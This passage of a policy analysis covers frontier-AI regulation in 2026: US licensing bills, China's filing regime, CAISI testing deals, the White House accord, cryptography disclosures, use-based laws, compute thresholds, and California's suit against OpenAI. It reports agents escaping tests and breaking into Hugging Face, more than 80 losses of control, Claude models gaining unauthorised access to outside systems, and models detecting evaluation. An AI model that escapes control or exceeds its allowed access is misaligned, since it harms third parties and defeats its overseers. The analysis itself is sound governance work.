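**The MONITOR Act** is the only one of the three that Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime, and they consider it, in effect, a formal version of the Trump administration's existing approach. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he had earlier praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and argued that legislation should require them at every company.

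The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most direct role. Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. The bill is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The sponsors had released an outline in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

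The draft also comes closer than the other two to Barnett's concern with what happens before release. CAISI could require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow or to restrict the resources used to develop them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without human involvement.

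These powers would start at different times. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders under the SAFE AI Act almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not start for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the Act's biggest problem. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write their rules, and large developers at least a year to publish frameworks and arrange audits. Under any of these bills, there would therefore be a period when the government could respond to an emergency but had no routine tests to help it foresee one.

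The bills also differ on who bears the burden of proof. A developer that needs approval must satisfy the regulator, so unclear evidence delays the release. If the government has only a power to block, officials must justify using it, and the company can release the model when the evidence is unclear. Because tests for dangerous capabilities are still unreliable, the evidence will often be unclear, and who bears the burden of proof may matter more than who runs the tests.

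According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic has proposed a bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. A rule this narrow makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike. But much of the danger that worries Barnett comes from what people could later do with a model, or build with its help, so it is not imminent when the model is released.

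### China's assessment and filing system

China already requires many AI services to pass a government review before they reach the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies set this requirement in 2023, in the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This applies to most public chatbots.

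Although the measures call this a filing, it works much like an approval. The company tests its service and submits the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration. That office reviews the application and may run its own tests before passing it to the national office. The company can launch the service after the authorities accept the filing, and by the end of 2024 they had accepted 302 services. Officials can also inspect a service later and require the provider to explain where its training data came from, how staff labelled it and how the algorithm works.

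In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that set numerical targets for the tests. Companies had to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the answers in a random sample had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions it was supposed to refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it was supposed to answer. The 5% limit stopped companies from passing with a chatbot that refused everything.

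China's experience shows that a government can review hundreds of AI services without halting the industry. But China's tests mostly concern the content of answers, including political content, and an official can judge whether an answer is acceptable by reading it. It is much harder to tell whether a model could carry out a major cyberattack or would deceive its developer.

The measures also exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train a model and use it internally without this review. The exemption makes sense for a system designed to control what the public sees, but it leaves out the stage that Barnett considers most important.

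### Delay

An approval requirement could delay useful products, including tools for finding and fixing security flaws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to pass through CAISI would be effective only if the agency had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Without them, the agency would have to make companies wait or approve models it had barely examined.

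Supporters can answer that very few companies would need approval. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers, and suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors. A few weeks of testing would also add little to the months that a company spends developing a major model. But companies update their models often, and the delays would add up if every small change needed a new test, so any approval law has to define which changes are large enough to require one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act left that definition to the Commerce Department.

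Some critics worry more that rules will go out of date. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organisation that supports independent verification, argued in reactions collected by Capitol Releases that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He prefers competing verifiers who can change their methods as the technology changes. The July bill adopted this idea, and would have revoked a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, but a weak one against government testing, because a public agency could update its methods too.

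Foreign competition is a harder problem. Barnett accepts that a country that slows its own developers risks falling behind its rivals, and concludes that lasting restraint would need international verification. A brief national test before release would slow developers far less than a ban on training, so it may not need an international agreement. But a country that often blocked models would eventually risk falling behind too.

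### Capture

A regulator can come to serve the companies it is supposed to control. In private verification, the most obvious source of this danger is developers paying their own evaluators. Anthropic's draft would allow such payments as long as they did not depend on the results, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient.

The July FRONTIER bill tried to deal with this problem by barring a developer and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, though the developer could still pay for the audit. It would also have required verifiers to disclose their funding. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. That threat would be weaker where failures are rare, as catastrophes are, because a lenient verifier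 might collect fees for years before anyone noticed.

Government evaluators do not need the developer's business, but they may hope to work for the company later, or come to share the outlook of the people they see every day. They also depend on the company's engineers to explain how the systems work. The SAFE AI Act would reduce the financial conflict of interest but might increase this social one. Officials could limit the risk by moving evaluators between companies and having a separate team repeat some of the tests.

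Large developers may also want approval rules because smaller rivals would struggle to afford them, and OpenAI's support for licensing in 2023 raises that suspicion. High thresholds are a reasonable safeguard. The July FRONTIER bill would have applied its verification duties only to the very largest developers. Its threshold for a frontier model was more than 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), so an ordinary start-up would not have needed even a safety framework.

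### False assurance

If a regulator approves a model, customers may assume it is safe and take fewer precautions. The company may cite the approval if it is sued. But the regulator may have missed a dangerous capability, especially since models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The regulator may also have tested a different version from the one people later use.

A law can limit approval's effect on lawsuits by keeping the developer responsible afterward. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the other duties would have consequences if companies were liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that follow the rules. It warns that the framework it reviewed stated this liability only as a general principle, not as a standard that courts could apply.

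The EU's approach avoids part of the problem because the AI Office does not approve models, so companies have no certificate to advertise. The disadvantage is that a model may reach millions of people before the Office has looked at it.

Unreliable tests also weaken the case for leaving the decision to developers, who use many of the same methods on their own models. If neither a company nor a regulator can tell whether a model is dangerous, the public bears the risk under a rule that allows release unless someone proves the model dangerous. Requiring approval shifts more of the burden to the developer, who can wait, run more tests or release a less capable model.

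## The case for voluntary cooperation between government and developers

Supporters of voluntary cooperation don't want to wait for Congress to pass one of the approval bills, and they expect developers to be more open with officials who cannot punish them. The Trump administration is the most prominent supporter. The executive order that the president signed on 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, commits the government to "working collaboratively with the private sector" and to not stifling innovation with burdensome regulation.

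Officials and developers can start work as soon as they agree on terms. The US testing body now called CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, a year before California passed SB 53. They can also change the terms without new legislation. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. This flexibility is useful when the technology moves quickly, but a later administration could use it to drop any test it disliked.

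The best argument for cooperation is that each side has secrets the other needs. Intelligence agencies know things about weapons and foreign hackers that they cannot put in a public test, and developers have unreleased models that they would not show to a rival. A company may also hesitate to hand over a model that lacks safeguards if the agency receiving it can fine the company for the results. The June order offers developers protection for their intellectual property, and nondisclosure and security requirements for the officials who handle their models.

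Supporters also worry about foreign competition. Trump called off a planned signing of the order on 21 May, saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026). The version he signed in June cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Fear of losing ground to China is a reasonable objection to long waits before release, but a much weaker objection to a legal duty to share information confidentially, which would take little time and give rivals nothing.

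### Testing agreements in the United States and Britain

CAISI's agreements let it test models before and after release. In May 2026 the agency announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or no safeguards so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

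The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, also depends on developers' consent because it has no legal power to demand a model. In late 2024 it worked with its American counterpart to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the British testers had used helpful-only models and prototypes of its safeguards, and had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse. CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have exploited them to take control of the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

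The testers found those flaws because the company gave them deep access and its engineers wanted to fix the problems. Officials would not have learned of the flaws from any published safety framework, and a regulator demanding documents might have missed them too. But when cooperation is voluntary, the developer decides which models to hand over and when. CAISI has seen some unreleased models but cannot tell whether it has seen all the important ones.

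### From voluntary testing to control over release

The June order goes further than these testing agreements. It requires the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Officials then had 60 days to design a framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose its first outside users. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but the order's text counts them from an earlier point, the planned release to "other trusted partners".

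Developers do not have to take part, and the order expressly states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. JURIST reports that Representative Don Beyer, who later co-sponsored the draft SAFE AI Act, criticised the order for still allowing companies to release powerful models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes, however, that the order is voluntary "in form" but sets up a substantial system for reviewing models. TechTarget adds that participation may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts.

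Developers soon had other reasons to cooperate. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and in response Anthropic took both models offline for everyone. Two weeks later the government let it offer Mythos 5 to a limited group, which included more than 100 companies and institutions (*US Allows Release of Anthropic's AI Model Amid National Security Concerns*, 2026). On the same day OpenAI announced that it would limit its new GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. OpenAI objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Stan reported that officials wanted to approve access customer by customer (*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, 2026).

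In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration had begun dictating which organisations could use the latest models. A White House official replied that it does not provide approvals for private companies' releases (CNBC, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime, but does not name the models or explain how officials stopped them.

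Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would turn this practice into law. They are right that officials have controlled access to some important models, but the public evidence does not show that every frontier model needs permission, and the order disclaims any such requirement. The export-control directive bound Anthropic. As far as is publicly known, OpenAI received only a request, though it came two weeks after OpenAI had seen the government take a rival's best models off the market.

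This informal system loses some advantages of both cooperation and approval. Companies may become more guarded once they know a test can lead to a ban. They also have no published standard to meet and no formal decision to challenge, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials treat competitors alike. Congress could provide those safeguards, but the administration prefers to keep the arrangement voluntary.

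### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk of xAI, which the White House lists as SpaceX. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI but did not sign the accord.

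The companies promised four layers of control:

- Internal controls would monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They would cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
- A team inside the company would check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent auditor or evaluator from outside would also check the controls.
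- An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acted on them.

Several signatories had recently disclosed that their models had reached other companies' systems during tests, which explains the promise about hacking. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. An executive order that Trump signed the same day told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", but added no safety duties.

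In some respects the accord is more ambitious than SB 53, which does not require an outside audit. But Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. Companies also appear to be able to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

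The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed on some at a 3 December meeting with the president's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the deadlines.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety | End of December 2026 |
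| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping to the accord | End of January 2027 |

These dates give journalists and officials something definite to check, but a company could meet all of them without learning much about its models. It has to hire an auditor by the end of December, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The company will also write the standards the auditor applies, which may not exist until a month later. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes a White House statement that refers to monitoring models "around critical areas". According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家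 (2026), nobody has yet fully defined those areas.

Earlier promises give some reason to doubt new ones. The Biden administration collected voluntary commitments from companies in 2023, adding eight companies that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). The commitments may have done some good, but they did not stop the industry from later becoming less transparent. A signatory that wanted its new promises to carry legal weight could write them into its California safety framework.

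### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that their unreleased models could find weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. VandeHei reports that these two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the underlying mathematics. This stayed secret for months. The companies believed they could plausibly crack encryption with enough computing power, though they had not done so.

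On 2 December the NSA publicly urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The warning caused alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting messages that rattled markets, after which the government and the companies coordinated their statements. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the flaws posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the post-quantum standards. They said they had reported the flaws promptly and consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They also planned to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended.

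Cooperation worked well here as a way of informing the government. SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because its definition of a critical safety incident does not cover the discovery of a mathematical weakness. A public report would also have been unwise, since the details could help attackers. Anthropic had published less dangerous findings. Its July paper, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), describes attacks on a digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods this time.

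It is much less clear whether the government could influence what the companies did next. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared China might steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them complied. The New York Times had reported a similar request from the NSA to OpenAI and Anthropic. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA disputed such reports on 8 December. The joint statement announced no pause. The companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They defended continued testing, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

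They may well be right, since American companies are not the only ones doing this research, and a pause would have left defenders knowing less. But if officials asked for a pause, the companies were free to weigh the request against their own judgement and commercial interests. The public cannot tell what officials asked for or how far each company complied.

The episode was also a fairly easy test of candour. The companies were reporting flaws in mathematics that other people had designed, and doing so made them look responsible. A developer would lose far more by reporting that a valuable new model is too dangerous to release. Some developers do volunteer embarrassing information, as Anthropic did when it reported four cases of Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but outsiders cannot count the cases that a company keeps to itself.

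OpenAI, which signed the accord and reported some of the cryptographic weaknesses, wants part of this cooperation made compulsory. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal framework, it argues that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments" and proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release, once the agency has enough staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, and could go ahead without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers could no longer refuse to have these models tested, but officials would still need their cooperation to stop a release.

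## The case for regulating uses instead of development

Disclosure laws, approval bills and testing agreements all focus on the model and the company that makes it. Supporters of regulating uses think most of the danger arises later, when people use the model. The same model can help a nurse or a fraudster write to a patient, and they want the law to pursue the fraudster. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who made this argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024, compares AI to the electric motor. The same motor could drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and governments can regulate each of those without licensing the motor.

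### Why safety depends on context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which it will be used. Their main example is the phishing email. A typical one mentions an urgent deadline and asks the recipient to open an attachment, much like the messages colleagues send each other every day. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model has no access to when it writes the email, so a developer that wanted its model to refuse every phishing request would have to make it refuse to write emails.

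Narayanan and Kapoor find the same pattern in biology, where most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask concern ordinary laboratory work. Even a model that never wrote anything false could help a propagandist, who could ask it for accurate summaries of real news stories and then add misleading context to them. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones. A model that has to guess the user's purpose will therefore help some bad users and turn away many good ones.

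Supporters of regulating uses would place most defences at the targets of attacks. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Companies that host models can also review an account's past activity. An investigator who reads hundreds of requests, and perhaps sees the attack that followed, can judge the user's intentions far better than a model answering one request.

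Narayanan and Kapoor make some exceptions. Child sexual abuse material is harmful whatever anyone does with it, so developers should train models to refuse to produce it. A model cannot verify whether the person shown in a requested intimate image has consented, but many developers refuse all such requests because they consider the loss of legitimate images acceptable. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to the essay, argues from cases like these that some safeguards work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, so a blanket rule against either makes little sense.

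The essay gives less support to leaving development alone than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor want outside experts to test new models so that defenders learn early what attackers will soon be able to do. They doubt that developers will test their own models well, because a company may prefer not to find problems with its own model. Governments could accept everything they say about context and still want to examine models before release.

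Their argument is weaker for AI agents, which carry out tasks themselves. An agent that writes the phishing email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the relevant context, and its developer can reasonably train it to stop. In 2024, when they wrote, people mostly used models to produce text and usually decided for themselves what to do with it.

### Laws that already apply

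Much of the law that governs harmful uses of AI was written before AI was widely used. An American employer that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the Civil Rights Act whether a manager or a program made the choice. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses someone credit to give the main reasons, even if complicated software made the decision. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical software according to its intended use, so a company needs the agency's permission to market a program that detects tumours, but not to train the general model it is built on. Consumer protection law forbids companies from deceiving customers about what any product can do.

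Experienced regulators enforce these laws, with decades of court decisions to guide them. A banking supervisor can recognize unfair lending without ever having trained a neural network. The laws also treat AI and its alternatives alike, so a business cannot escape a duty by switching between software and staff.

Laws that regulate uses of AI can sometimes reach the supplier as well as the user. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, which sells candidate-screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, considers product liability one of the most promising ways to prevent harm from AI because it focuses on defects in the product. A court can ask whether a chatbot was unreasonably dangerous for its intended customers without deciding whether the underlying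 model is safe in general.

### The cost to research

Rules on development apply before anyone knows what a model will be good for, so they burden harmless uses along with dangerous ones. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large model, regardless of whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li had warned that the bill would also hurt universities. Companies that feared responsibility for other people's modifications might stop releasing open-weight models, and academics who cannot afford to train their own would have less to study.

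This objection was stronger against SB 1047 than it is against the disclosure laws that followed. Few, if any, universities can afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and a company with $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a safety framework. A ban on training above a fixed amount of compute, or a long wait for approval, would hinder researchers much more. So the argument about research is a good reason for governments to keep controls on development narrow, but not to do without them.

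### Three state laws on uses

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can sustain a relationship with the user. The operator must make clear that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also have a procedure to stop the chatbot from producing content that encourages suicide, and to refer users in crisis to a helpline. If the operator knows that a user is a child, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law imposes none of these duties on the operator of a customer-service bot, even if it runs on the same model.

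An Illinois law that took effect on the same day bars employers from using AI in hiring, promotion or dismissal if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group. They also may not use postcodes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic, and they must tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these decisions. The duties fall on the employer, who knows what the job requires and whom it rejected.

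In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law, which would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and deployers to carry out regular impact assessments. After businesses objected, legislators postponed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new version, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 and covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care.

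A business must now tell people that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can correct wrong information and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The law no longer includes the impact assessments or the general duty of care, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce it.

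These laws set requirements that would not make sense for a general-purpose model. A three-hour reminder would be absurd in a coding tool, and a model's developer cannot explain why a particular landlord rejected a tenant. But Colorado's retreat suggests that rules on use are no easier to pass than rules for developers, since they burden many more businesses. Even the reduced Colorado law requires developers to give customers documentation of a system's intended uses and limits, because an employer or a bank cannot work these out alone. Officials may also struggle to find violations among so many businesses.

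### Liability after harm

Legislators will not foresee every harmful use. Liability covers some of those they miss by letting a court order compensation, penalties or a change of conduct after harm occurs. A company that expects to pay for harm also has a reason to prevent it, and can choose the cheapest precautions without waiting for a regulator. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody yet has a good way to divide responsibility for misuse. The developer, the business that built the product and the person who misused it may all have contributed.

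American courts are beginning to work on the question. In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Florida sued in June on ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes the product claims as the most consequential. Eight more states sued on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. Their examples of harm include chatbots that encouraged delusions or gave dangerous medical advice.

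The EU has made such claims easier to win. Its new product liability directive covers software, including AI systems, that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. Injured people must show that the product was defective and caused their injury, but not that the maker was careless. If the maker withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to produce, the court must presume that the product was defective. This helps claimants who have no other way to find out how the system works.

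### Harm before any use

All these rules apply only after somebody starts using a product. Some of the worst risks can arise earlier, while a company is training or testing a model. A thief could steal the weights before release, or an agent could escape from a test, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July. SB 243 and the Illinois and Colorado laws would not have applied to that break-in, because nobody had deployed a chatbot or rejected a job applicant. The EU directive does not make a developer liable for a model it has never put on the market.

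Korzekwa (2023) complained in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that many proposals for regulating AI do not account for the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful systems safely. A car maker can usually find a fault in the factory without endangering anyone outside it, but testing a very capable agent can itself be dangerous because the agent may act on other people's computers during the test.

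Supporters of regulating uses can reply that general liability law also covers how a company develops its products. A chemical firm is responsible for an explosion in its laboratory even if it never sells the chemical. If the same principle applies to AI, developers already have a reason to test carefully, and governments may not need special rules for development. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack will test this argument.

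### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns development much more than use. Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment with exploitable flaws. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

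Bonta also accuses the company of deceiving the public with assurances that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public* (Wells, 2026) quotes him rejecting the idea that people can "pass off the blame to machines".

The complaint's title page cites two laws, neither of them about AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A section of the Civil Code, dating from 1872, lets public officials end a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public. Officials once used nuisance law to shut down gunpowder stores in cities, where the danger was plain before any explosion. Bonta similarly argues that OpenAI's experiments threaten any computer connected to the internet.

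The courts may not accept this. OpenAI could argue that the known attacks, which hit particular organisations, interfered with private property rather than a public right. Courts also disagree about how far nuisance law extends. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance ruling against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes, but in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out one against an opioid manufacturer. The deception claim is more conventional, but it depends on what OpenAI had promised, so a developer that made no public assurances would be harder to sue for deception.

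Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and any profits from the alleged practices. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. They could be far larger if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. But Bonta mainly wants an order requiring the company to change how it works.

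By early December, no court had ruled on the allegations against OpenAI. A company spokesman, quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, said the state was singling out one company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. His point about the industry has some support. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, notes that the testing organisation METR told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems, or on written instructions, to keep models under control during tests.

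The suit shows that a state can use liability to challenge development. California has no inspectors, but its investigation led OpenAI to admit to Attorney General Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. However, Bonta says that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. A judge can order the company to produce more, but that may take months or years, while developers keep releasing new models.

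The investigation also began only after the attack had become public. If Hugging Face had not noticed the intrusion, Bonta might have had nothing to investigate. And the damages for the largest harms might be more than any company could pay. Four advocacy groups sued five frontier developers under the same law in November, and Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that all the world's insurers together might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If a company is motivated by money, it has too little reason to prevent damage it could never pay for.

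A court order could prevent future harm, but it would also undermine the idea that the law can leave development alone. Hyperdimensional's *For All Issues So Triable* describes a similar problem in an earlier case against OpenAI, in which the parents of a teenager named Raine asked a judge to require age checks for ChatGPT, a demand that amounted to public policy. If Bonta gets the order he wants, a judge will decide how OpenAI must test and monitor its unreleased models. Competitors' lawyers would certainly read the order, but it would bind only OpenAI.

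## Which developers and models the rules reach

A legislature that wants to cover every frontier developer has to define them in advance, including companies not yet founded, and before anyone knows what their next models will be able to do. Most frontier laws therefore set a threshold for training compute.

### Counting the operations

Engineers usually estimate the compute for a training run with a short formula:

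training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are mostly the network's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the network. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, so the formula counts only those.

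For a model with a trillion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 12 times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and slightly above California's 10^26. With 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10^25, and California's law would not cover the model, although it would probably be almost as capable. An outsider might not know whether the model was above California's threshold. Epoch AI's estimates from benchmark scores were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and an error of that size could put the first model anywhere between about 5.5 × 10^25 and 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

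In California, crossing the compute threshold is enough to make a general-purpose model a "frontier model". According to FPF's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), the total includes compute used for later fine-tuning and other modifications as well as for the first training run. Kodama and Chen write that the law applies to developers as soon as they begin a run of that size.

Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that to be classified as posing systemic risk, a model must have these capabilities and also meet the Act's separate definition of systemic risk. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold.

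*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) urges the European Commission to consider designating ESM3, a model that designs proteins, even though its developers trained it with about 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. Biological models generally need much less compute than chatbots, so a threshold that suits chatbots can be far too high for them. The Commission would still have to accept that a protein model is general-purpose. California has no power to designate models below its own compute threshold, so a model like ESM3 falls outside its law whatever it can do.

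### Why legislators chose compute

In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made what became the standard case for compute thresholds. They argued that training compute correlates with capability, that a developer can calculate it before training ends, and that outsiders could in principle verify it. They recommended using it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and warned against using it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

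CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* adds that a high threshold automatically spares small developers, who cannot afford such large training runs. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating dangerous capabilities would be more direct, but notes that people often discover them only after training or even after release. Either is too late if the danger is that someone will steal the model or lose control of it.

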